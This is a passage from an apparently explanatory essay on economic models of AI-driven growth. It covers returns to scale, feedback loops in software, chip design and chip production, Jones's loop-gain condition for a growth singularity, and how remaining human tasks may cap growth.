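Underneath this is a general rule about returns to scale, which is how much output rises when every input rises together. Suppose doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2^d. If F is the bundle of inputs and people invest a share s of output in enlarging it, then in suitable units

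Y = F^d and dF/dt = sY

The growth rate of output is d times the growth rate of F, which works out as

growth of Y = d × s × Y^(1 − 1/d)

This is the earlier growth formula with e = 1 − 1/d, so growth is exponential when d is one, hyperbolic when d is above one, and slowing when d is below one. With fixed technology, d should be close to one, because adding a second identical set of factories and workers should double output. AI that replaces workers therefore moves the economy from slowing growth to exponential growth, but not to hyperbolic growth.

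Models with quite different details suggest that full automation would lead to fast growth at a steady rate. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and let AI take over those that need more and more computing. Once labour is no longer scarce, output in their model is proportional to machines plus workers. In a simulation where AI can do every task after 20 years, growth settles at 18% a year, compared with about 2% if automation continues at its traditional pace. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, consider robots that build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. They tentatively think that a self-replicating stock might take about a year with current physical technology, and that its growth rate would stay constant unless the technology improved.

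Binder gets a constant growth rate without using a smooth production formula. US government tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and Binder adds how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. Binder uses these to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. With free labour, factories running around the clock and all output reinvested, the economy doubles in about ten months. Including the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays lengthens this to 1.2 years. If people save at a more ordinary rate, it takes 2.2 years. The US couldn't start at that pace, because it makes too many services and consumer goods. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of the economy to about 17% to reach the fastest growth, and Binder estimates that the switch would take several years.

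The price of an AI worker matters more in Erdil and Besiroglu's model than in Binder's. In Erdil and Besiroglu's, raising it from $20,000 to $200,000 cuts long-run growth by four-fifths, from 25% a year to 5%. In Binder's, making robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts growth by only about two-fifths. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows a factory to make up for missing machines with more workers, so cheap AI workers can speed up growth without limit. Binder uses present-day production methods, in which a steel mill needs a furnace however many workers it has. That seems more realistic for the first few years, and it makes the result less sensitive to the guess about the brain. But it also means that making AI workers cheaper soon stops raising growth, because the supply of machines limits output.

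Delays between investment and its effects slow growth, but growth remains exponential. Erdil and Besiroglu model each dollar of investment as taking effect gradually. By their formula, an average delay of one year would reduce 30% growth to about 24%, and five years would reduce it to about 16%.

By the earlier definitions, such an economy might have explosive growth in the first sense but not in the second. Even the first is borderline, because with a fifth of output invested, Erdil and Besiroglu's model passes 30% growth a year only if c is below about $15,000, which is also their estimate of c. They think growth that fast is about as likely as not this century, given AI that can do nearly all work. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, replies that Binder shows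 such an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

### What changes when machines do research

So far technology has stayed fixed. Now suppose that the same machines and AI workers, with K standing for both, also do research that makes them more productive:

Y = AK

dK/dt = sAK

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) K^g

Here A is the output of each unit of K, and A's growth rate is K^g/A^b. The constant g measures how much additional machines speed up research. The constant b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger b is, the more research it takes to raise A by another 1%.

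Machines multiply at the rate sA. Research keeps pace with the growing difficulty if K^g rises as fast as A^b, and for that, b times the growth rate of A must equal g times sA. Multiplying through by A gives

dA/dt ≈ (gs/b)A^2

This is an approximation, because it treats the growth rate of A as steady when it is actually rising. If we allow for the rise, the path has the same form with a smaller constant:

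dA/dt = (gs/(1 + b))A^2

This is hyperbolic growth, the e = 1 case in the earlier comparison. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, b, affects only the constant in front, so a larger b delays the date at which the formula diverges but doesn't prevent it.

But it can postpone it by a lot. In the following example, people invest a fifth of output, g is one, and each $1 of machines and AI workers initially produces $1.25 a year, about the same as in the $20,000 case above. K therefore initially grows by 25% a year in every row.

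| b | Research needed to keep the same growth rate after A doubles | Growth of A at the start | Years until the formula diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12.5% | 8 |
| 3 | 8 times as much | 6.25% | 16 |
| 9 | 512 times as much | 2.5% | 40 |

If b were 99, the wait would be 400 years, and for most of that time nobody could distinguish the economy from one growing exponentially. In the best-known estimate, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the ratio of g to b is about a third for the US economy as a whole, which corresponds to the middle row. But their estimate is based on human researchers in an economy whose technology mostly made workers more productive, so it may not apply under full automation.

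The difficulty of finding new ideas can't stop the process because the machines would multiply even if A stood still. Research effort therefore grows at least exponentially, which is enough to keep A rising, slowly or quickly. Each rise in A then makes the machines multiply faster. But if AI workers and machines wear out faster than investment replaces them, K shrinks, research dwindles, and the loop may never start. This could happen if AI workers are expensive enough.

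Something similar may already have happened with people. For most of history, better technology produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek point out that the economist Michael Kremer used the same equations, with people in place of machines, to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when richer societies no longer had more children. On this account, full automation would restore that feedback. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this moderately strong evidence, but note that researchers dispute both the quality of the ancient data and how well a smoothly accelerating curve fits it.

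A more serious doubt concerns the research equation, in which enough machines can speed up research by any amount. Some research may consist of experiments that have to happen one after another. If so, adding machines brings technological progress closer to a maximum speed but never past it. Trammell and Korinek show that full automation then gives double exponential growth, without a singularity. Better technology might also raise the maximum, but they think we can only speculate about that today. Research has a commercial limit too, because if new inventions arrive so fast that each one is obsolete within weeks, inventors can't earn back what they spent and will invest less in research.

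Ord's point about generation time also applies here. Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual delays wouldn't rule out a singularity, because in their formula some of each dollar's effect arrives immediately. But if every new machine took at least six months to build, growth could still accelerate without reaching infinity.

### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

Trammell and Korinek keep two kinds of automation apart. If AI automates production, machines can make more machines, which they call self-replication. If AI automates research and development, machines can make better machines, which they call self-improvement. Many discussions of AI and growth run the two together, but they have different effects:

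| What AI automates | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|
| Production, with fixed technology | Exponential, possibly very fast |
| Production, with technology improving at a steady rate | Double exponential |
| Research only | Anything from slightly faster than today to hyperbolic |
| Production and research | Hyperbolic, unless research has a maximum speed |

If all research is automated but people still do essential work in production, the stock of machines can grow only as fast as technology and the population allow. In the standard model, with Bloom and colleagues' estimate, technology now improves about a third as fast as the population grows, and automating all research raises that to half. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Technology could improve much faster at first, as investment poured into research, but that wouldn't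 last.

Other estimates are more favourable to self-improvement. The number of researchers working on computer chips has grown only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which suggests a ratio of about five instead of a third. That ratio would be enough for hyperbolic growth if research needed only chips. Trammell and Korinek caution that research may also need information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as what happens when people use a new product. If so, even a huge number of excellent AI researchers would eventually run short of information. They also expect that automated research would soon find ways to automate production, so the period when only research is automated might be brief.

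The revenue loop resembles this research-only case. It has part of the third step, since its developers use AI to build better AI, but it lacks the first two because customers' total spending, like labour in the Solow model, is the input that reinvestment can't increase. A developer that doubles its chips, data centres and staff still faces the same customers' budgets, whereas a fully automated economy that doubles all its inputs also doubles its output.

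In the economy-wide loop, an AI developer need not own the extra workers. A mining company, a chip factory and a builder could each buy some, and together these businesses could produce more of the inputs for the next round.

### How strong the feedback has to be

The original singularity examples come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), a paper on what happens as AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in production and research. Trammell noticed and corrected an error in one of its proofs. Charles Jones, a co-author, suspected that a cleaner proof existed and made finding it a test for AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one in December 2025, and Jones published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

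The example covers the approach to full automation as well as the end point. Let p be the share of production tasks that machines can do, and let g now be the share of research tasks. A 1% improvement in technology raises output directly by x%. As before, b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth then diverges in finite time if

(x/(1 − p)) × (g/b) > 1

Jones's note calls the left side the loop gain. The first factor is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when technology improves by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when the stock of machines rises by 1%. Each round of feedback is larger than the last if one trip around the loop turns a 1% gain into more than 1%, and the feedback fades if the result is less than 1%.

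The proof has three steps:

1. Replace K with k = K^(1 − p) and A with a = A^b. This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving wear aside, k then grows in proportion to a power of a, and a grows in proportion to a power of k. The product of the two powers is the loop gain.
2. Combine the two equations into one. Once a is large enough, it grows at least as fast as a constant times a^h, where h depends on the two powers.
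3. Check when h is above one. This happens exactly when the loop gain is above one, and growth then diverges in finite time.

Wear doesn't change the condition, because it removes a fixed percentage of the machines each year, while the feedback adds a rising percentage that eventually exceeds the losses.

As p approaches one, the first factor grows without limit, so the condition holds for any positive g and any finite b. The earlier derivation reached the same result from the other direction.

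Korinek and Suh's Proposition 11 is this condition with x set to one. It requires that g/((1 − p)b) exceed one, and it assumes that people save a constant share of output, that machines don't wear out, and that production and research each get a constant share of the machines. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that b is 10, and AI can do only half of research, then AI must do more than 95% of production tasks to meet the condition. If b is 100, it must do more than 99.5%. Korinek and Suh emphasise that the condition can hold for any finite b if enough of production is automated.

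The proposition also assumes that other tasks can partly make up for the ones machines can't do, which matters a lot whenever p is below one. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually limit both output and ideas, but their model of the singularity omits these resources.

Stating a condition for a singularity is also different from forecasting one. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, though he thinks it will perhaps be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

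## The case that partial automation is enough

Jones's loop gain can exceed one before AI does everything. In Korinek and Suh's example, though, AI still had to do more than 95% of production tasks, partly because the difficulty of finding new ideas rose very quickly. Davidson and colleagues get a much lower threshold. They divide research into AI software, computer chips and all other technology, and calculate that growth would become superexponential once AI did about 13% of the work in production and in each kind of research. Much of the difference comes from chips, which have improved far more per unit of research effort than technology in general.

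### The economic and technological feedback loops

The economic feedback loop is the economy-wide loop with research added. Output pays for chips, and some of the AI workers running on them do research. Their discoveries raise output, which pays for more chips.

In the technological feedback loop, progress in one kind of research speeds up another. Better software gets more work out of each chip, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, some of which can work on chip design. Better chips then run more AI researchers to work on software. This can continue even if spending on chips stays level, as long as better chips keep replacing old ones.

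Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against both loops. But the loops' effects add up, so together they might keep growth accelerating even if each is too weak to do so alone.

### Adding up the feedback

The amount of AI labour is the product of three things: how much people spend on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much work the software gets out of that computing. If each rises by 1%, AI labour rises by about 3%.

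Now suppose that the economy gets 1% more AI labour from somewhere. As before, f is the automated share, here the fraction of a sector's human tasks that AI has taken over. Once investment and research have had time to respond, four things happen:

- In production, the total supply of labour rises by f(production) percent. Machines accumulate to match, so output rises by the same percentage, and so does spending on chips if people invest a constant share of output.
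- In software research, effort rises by f(software research) percent, and software efficiency eventually rises by about 1 times as much.
- In chip research, effort rises by f(chip research) percent, and the computing that a dollar buys eventually rises by about 5 times as much.
- In other research, effort rises by f(other research) percent, and output eventually rises by about 0.53 times as much. This also increases spending on chips.

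The sum of these effects is the further increase in AI labour that the first 1% brings about. Growth is superexponential if that increase is itself more than 1%, so the condition is

f(production) + 1 × f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) + 0.53 × f(other research) > 1

If software and chips never improved, this would be Jones's condition, rearranged.

With AI doing 10% of the work everywhere, for example, the first 1% leads to another 0.75%, which leads to another 0.57%. The feedback fades, and the economy settles at a faster but constant growth rate. At 20%, the first 1% leads to another 1.5%, which leads to another 2.3%. Growth speeds up a good deal even below the threshold, because each round of feedback sets off another. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would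 double the economy's long-run growth rate.

| What AI does | Left side of the condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything | 0.75 | Faster than today, but steady |
| All production, no research | 1.00 | Exponential |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| A fifth of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| 13.3% of everything | 1.00 | On the threshold |
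| 15% of everything | 1.13 | Superexponential |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Superexponential |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | Superexponential |

Full automation of production reaches exactly 1, which matches the earlier result for robots that build robots with fixed technology.

Full automation of software research also reaches 1. A further 5% of production adds 0.05, 5% of chip research adds 0.25, and 5% of other research adds not quite 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Chip research therefore supplies about three-quarters of the margin above the threshold. (The shorter account puts the effect of automating a chip research task at about ten times that of automating a production task. By these coefficients it is five times, and ten is closer to the ratio between chip research and other research.)

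The row for automating a fifth of chip research is hard to believe. Taken literally, it implies that growth would be on the edge of accelerating without end even if people still did all other work. That is a reason to check where the 5 comes from.

### How firm the coefficients are

The coefficient on production follows from the rule that doubling every input doubles output, so it isn't an estimate. The other three depend on the history of research.

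The 0.53 comes from Bloom and colleagues' finding that, across the US economy as a whole, 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Better technology also leads people to accumulate more machines, so when workers earn about 60% of all income, output rises by 0.32/0.6, or 0.53%. This number could easily be wrong, but halving it would raise the 13.3% threshold only to 13.8%.

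The figure of 5 matters far more, and it also goes back to Bloom and colleagues. In Todd's rough version of the history, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, a little over four doublings, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, about 20 doublings. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment.

But the 5 was the return on all spending on chip research, including equipment and experiments, and AI that can only think would replace only part of that. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which reduces the 5 to 3. They double this to about 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and lower it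 further because many experts think current chip technology is nearing its physical limits. They give no final figure but conclude that it is "comfortably above 1", and they call the paper a rough research note.

The historical number may also be too high because chip designers have long used faster computers and better design programs to make the next generation of chips. Some of the progress that the estimate attributes to more research spending probably came from this feedback loop.

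For software, the case depends on whether the true return is slightly above or slightly below 1. Davidson and colleagues draw on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year, so efficiency triples. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare this with research inputs (mainly staff and experimental compute), which have also roughly tripled each year, and so get a return of 1. The other estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, which would give returns of 0.4 and 2.1 with the same growth in inputs.

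*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, based mostly on how fast the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen. The return was above one in 56% of its simulations, so the data are weak evidence on whether the true value is above or below one. Better measurements of efficiency growth would help most to settle this.

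Changing the two doubtful coefficients gives these results:

| Coefficient on software | Coefficient on chips | Threshold if AI does the same share of everything | All software research plus 5% of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 12% | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 18% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 0.63 |

The threshold for equal automation depends mainly on the coefficient for chips, and the software case depends mainly on the one for software. Automating some other work can fairly easily make up for a low software coefficient. If that coefficient were 0.5 and the others were right, automating all of software research and 8% of everything else would be enough.

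Even in the last row, AI would have to do only a third of all work, so partial automation could still be enough if the coefficients were badly wrong. The formula's assumptions are easier to dispute, including the assumption that research keeps speeding up no matter how many AI workers join it.

### Adding researchers without limit

A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team doing the same work as the first adds almost nothing, because a discovery only needs to be made once. Trammell (2026) bases an objection on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Adding researchers helps only if someone can divide the work, prevent duplication and combine the results. Even then, a robot factory that hired every engineer alive would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers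 would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Standard growth models allow for duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the speed of progress, but they assume that each doubling helps as much as the last. Trammell thinks that at any moment there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful, and that the limit rises as people invent better ways of dividing the work. For example, a good simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and Anthropic's agent teams let more AI systems work on one project.

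What happens after automation depends on how fast that limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort, the usual result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology itself improves, growth still diverges, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep technology improving at a constant rate, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate forever.

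Researchers were scarce in the past, so this limit probably mattered little, and historical data can't show how much it would matter when they are plentiful. That weakens the case for Davidson and colleagues' condition more than an error in any single coefficient would. Historical returns below one would still rule out an explosion from self-improving software alone, but returns above one no longer guarantee it.

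AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy starts out knowing whatever the others know. Trammell expects this to greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together, though the increase may happen only once. Hardly anyone has tried to measure this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

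### What the simulation adds

The condition determines whether growth keeps accelerating but not how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic. For that, Davidson and colleagues run a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. It is the source of the six-year singularity mentioned earlier, with full automation of software research and 5% of everything else. With 15% automation everywhere, output takes about 16 years to diverge, and with 20% about nine. (The paper's text gives the last two the wrong way round. The note to its figure has them right.)

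Full software automation reaches that point before 20% automation everywhere, although its total in the condition is lower (1.33 against 1.51). This is probably because software was improving fastest to begin with. A new program can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready, whereas extra production requires saving, investment and construction before it adds AI labour.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy only slightly past the threshold might take many decades to diverge. In the earlier growth formula, an economy that starts out growing at 10% a year diverges after 20 years if e is 0.5, but after 100 years if e is 0.1.

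Their dates are probably too early for another reason. The simulated economy initially invests 66% of its output, while the world now invests about a quarter. A lower investment share wouldn't prevent superexponential growth, because the condition for such growth doesn't include that share, but it would delay growth that depends on new chips and machines.

The simulation also sets automation to its final level at the start and keeps it there. Starting at the final level makes the dates too early, because real firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Keeping the level fixed makes the dates too late, because AI that could do all software research would probably later automate other work. It isn't clear which error is larger.

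The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues agree that tasks only people can do might hold back growth, but they find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset this.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Partial automation can also mean that AI does all the work in a small part of the economy. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which this might happen in the AI industry and its suppliers. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, AI takes over the research that people at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, now do to improve chips. In the third, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials.

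| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into production | 65% | 75% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

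All these numbers are rough guesses. The percentages assume that AI has already taken over all the work in the loop, and they don't account for regulation or war. Davidson is an author of both Forethought's estimates and the four-term condition, which rely on much of the same historical data, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

The reasoning is the same as for the condition, and the returns from several loops again add together. In chip production, robots that build more robots and factories already give a return of about one, so a slight improvement in robot technology raises it above one, unless scarce materials lower it again. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* likewise presents the case for self-improvement as stronger in physical industry than in software.

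If the three loops succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 96.5% chance that at least one would accelerate by itself. Forethought gives only 90% for all three together, even though weak loops can help each other. That is lower because the loops could easily fail together. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out not to help much with research.

The software loop should start first, but it is thus the least likely to accelerate by itself. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI developers can watch their own staff do it, so they can probably automate it soonest. Chip production has the strongest feedback but needs capable robots and years of building. This leads to one of Forethought's scenarios, in which software improves about a thousand-fold in a burst and slows down, and progress speeds up again only after the chip industry has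 expanded. In another, software and chip design are not enough to start the acceleration, which begins gradually with robots and factories.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only when those 4.5 points also double the productivity of AI research, or roughly 15% per point.

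The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and even twofold would mean only about 4% per point.

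These are averages over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. Each new model may therefore add more than the average.

Nine is also three-fifths of fifteen, so automation in other sectors could make up the software loop's shortfall. If the software term in the four-term condition were 0.6, automating about 6% of everything else would bring the total to 1. This calculation combines two different models and is not a forecast. But automation elsewhere doesn't seem to have gone that far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by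 1.4% over the next three years.

### Whether the loop still needs outside customers

The software loop doesn't need growing sales. Cunningham and colleagues define it as self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of people. A developer with such a loop could therefore keep improving its software faster and faster even after reaching the limit of its customers' budgets. It would still need income from customers or investors to pay for electricity, staff and replacement chips, but that income could stay level.

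Such a developer might not do much for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI may get better very quickly at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, while learning little about running a hospital or repairing a roof. The software loop would then accelerate while customers' spending grew at its usual pace.

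More chips do require more money. Todd imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does a knowledge worker's job, bringing in $20 an hour or more. Chip production would then attract trillions of dollars. But at first, human-run businesses with limited budgets would have to pay the $20. Until AI raises output across the economy, reinvesting that money in chips is still the revenue loop, even if AI designs the chips.

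In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, more capable AI produces more of Y, and Y pays for more compute. They note that Y can stand for either a country's output or a single AI company's revenue. A company's feedback weakens once its share of customers' spending levels off. The whole economy doesn't face this limit, because the extra goods it produces are themselves what people invest, so its growth doesn't depend on a share of some larger budget.

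An automated part of the economy could also become independent of outside buyers if it made everything it used. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) describes such a group of industries, including mines, power stations, machine builders and chip factories. They would need no human workers and no supplies from the rest of the economy, so it wouldn't matter whether AI could also replace doctors or babysitters. The mines would sell to the steel mills, and the steel mills to the robot makers. Binder calculates that if the owners reinvested half of the output, production would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people outside.

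This requires nearly complete automation at every stage of heavy industry, which is much more than 15% of the work in each sector. When AI does 15% of the work, people still earn wages for the rest and buy most consumer goods, and nearly all firms still depend on human staff. Davidson and colleagues' model doesn't track these purchases. It covers the whole economy, so whatever people don't consume is invested. If their condition is right, growth could begin to accelerate while an AI developer still sold almost everything to human-run firms, as long as AI was also raising those firms' output.

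## The case that the remaining human tasks hold growth back

Davidson and colleagues' condition assumes that the same percentage increase in AI labour is equally useful however much of it there already is. If AI does a fifth of the work, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to the total supply of labour, whether the economy has a thousand AI workers or a trillion. The main argument against rapid acceleration is that this assumption can't be right, because an economy's tasks depend on each other. A trillion AI workers confined to a fifth of the tasks would spend most of their time waiting for people to do the rest.

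Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, illustrates this with a desktop computer. It has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive. Jones calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

Aghion, Jones and Jones built a growth model around this idea, in which machines take over a rising share of tasks on a schedule the model takes as given. Each time machines take over a task, they are spread across more tasks, while people concentrate on fewer and get more done in each. Once machines are plentiful, only the second effect matters much, so growth depends on how fast people can hand tasks over. If people must always do even a few essential tasks, output is eventually limited by how many people there are and how good they are at those tasks.

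### What the last tenth of tasks does to AI labour

Whether the remaining human tasks hold growth back depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, t, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. When t is below one, every task is essential, meaning that no amount of work on the others can replace it.

Suppose AI does some tasks and people do the rest. Effective labour is the amount of ordinary human labour that would be as productive as this mixture. If AI labour grows by 1%, effective labour grows by this percentage:

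1/(1 + x^(1/t)\*(C/L)^((1 − t)/t))

Here x is the ratio of tasks that only people can do to tasks that AI can do, C is the amount of AI labour, and L is the amount of human labour. When t is one, C/L drops out and the expression equals the automated share, which Davidson and colleagues use in their condition. When t is below one, the expression shrinks toward zero as AI labour grows.

In the following example, AI can do 90% of tasks, so x is one-ninth, and t is 0.5.

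| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour (C/L) | Gain in effective labour from 1% more AI labour | Effective labour, as a multiple of human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.89% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.45% | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 93 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99 |

With these numbers, effective labour is 1/(0.81/C + 0.01/L). As AI labour (C) grows, 0.81/C shrinks towards zero but 0.01/L doesn't, so effective labour can never exceed 100 times human labour (L). One factor of ten comes from moving everybody into a tenth of the tasks. Gans reports in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that Amodei described this for a single job in May 2026, saying that once AI does 90% of it, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The other factor of ten comes from the abundance of what AI produces, which can partly make up for the scarce tasks.

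(The top row is somewhat artificial, because the formula keeps people out of the tasks AI can do even when AI workers are scarce. If people could help with those tasks, the gain at C/L = 1 would be 0.5%, and the formula would apply only once AI labour was more than nine times human labour.)

A hundredfold ceiling still leaves room for a lot of growth. If the stock of machines grew to match, output could also rise about a hundredfold, which would take more than 17 years at 30% a year. If AI did 90% of the tasks in every sector, Davidson and colleagues' coefficients would imply accelerating growth until AI labour was about 530 times human labour, when the gain would fall below their 13% threshold.

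The ceiling is very sensitive to both guesses. This table gives the maximum effective labour as a multiple of human labour:

| Share of tasks left to people | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 32 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 720 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest while AI does around half of all tasks or less. Once AI does nearly all of them, the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks is so high that it may not matter for decades, and the argument then depends on how long it takes to reach that level of automation.

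### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American history to study whether the remaining human tasks hold growth back. In their model, firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. Their data on output, inputs and incomes come from national statistics and cover private business and agriculture since 1950, and four narrower industries since 1987.

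No dataset records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks for each sector and had a language model judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them. They call this their "heroic measurement". By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

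Handing a task to machines doesn't raise productivity immediately, because firms switch when machines and people would do the task at the same cost. The gain comes later, as machines keep getting better at the task while people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped handing over tasks in 1950 but machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did, the US would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

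In their model, if capital's share of income is steady, automation's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker equals the share of remaining tasks automated each year divided by (1 − t). Jones and Tonetti set t at 0.3, so automating 1.7% of remaining tasks a year contributes about 2.4% growth, almost exactly the rate at which labour's productivity grew on their measure. By the same rule, growth of 30% a year would require automating about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year.

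The value of 0.3 comes from a large literature on how easily capital replaces labour. If anything, those estimates should be too high for t, because they include the effect of switching tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of US business income that goes to information technology, which rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When a product becomes abundant but can't replace other things, its share of income falls, so this fits a low t. But the data come from a period when computers took on new work slowly. AI that could move into new tasks as it got cheaper might well take a growing share of income.

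I would put less weight on the automation counts than on the elasticity.

If the true automation rate were half what ChatGPT reported, machines' advantage over people in private business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year, and nearly all past productivity growth could have come from sources other than automation.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of US output, and unlimited software would raise output by about 2% with t at 0.5, or 0.9% with t at 0.3. Unlimited amounts of all the thinking people do at computers, which Jones and Tonetti estimate is a third of output, would add only 18%. But in these calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by 48% instead of 18% under the same formula, before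 any new investment.

### Slow and fast paths

In the simulations, part of output also pays for research, which produces new ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. This is the economy-wide loop with weak links included. Jones and Tonetti run the simulations with machines throughout the economy improving either at the rate seen in private business or at the rate seen in the computer industry, where machines took over 4.2% of people's remaining tasks each year.

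At the slower speed, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. At the faster speed, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones has since revised the model in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The slow path hardly changes, but growth on the fast path reaches 13%, in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

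Each speed has three versions, which differ in what eventually happens to human tasks:

- If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes.
- If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. Jones and Tonetti set this at 0.5% a year, by introspection.
- If the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, the result depends on the strength of the feedback.

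At the slower speed, the three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so economic data from the next few decades might not show which one applies.

For the third version, Jones and Tonetti calculate a feedback strength much like Jones's loop gain. It is 0.95 at the slower speed and 2.06 at the faster one, and growth explodes when it is above one. With the population growing by 1% a year, a strength of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%. The historical data are not nearly precise enough to distinguish 0.90 from 0.95, so the slow path is better evidence about growth this century than about the long-run rate.

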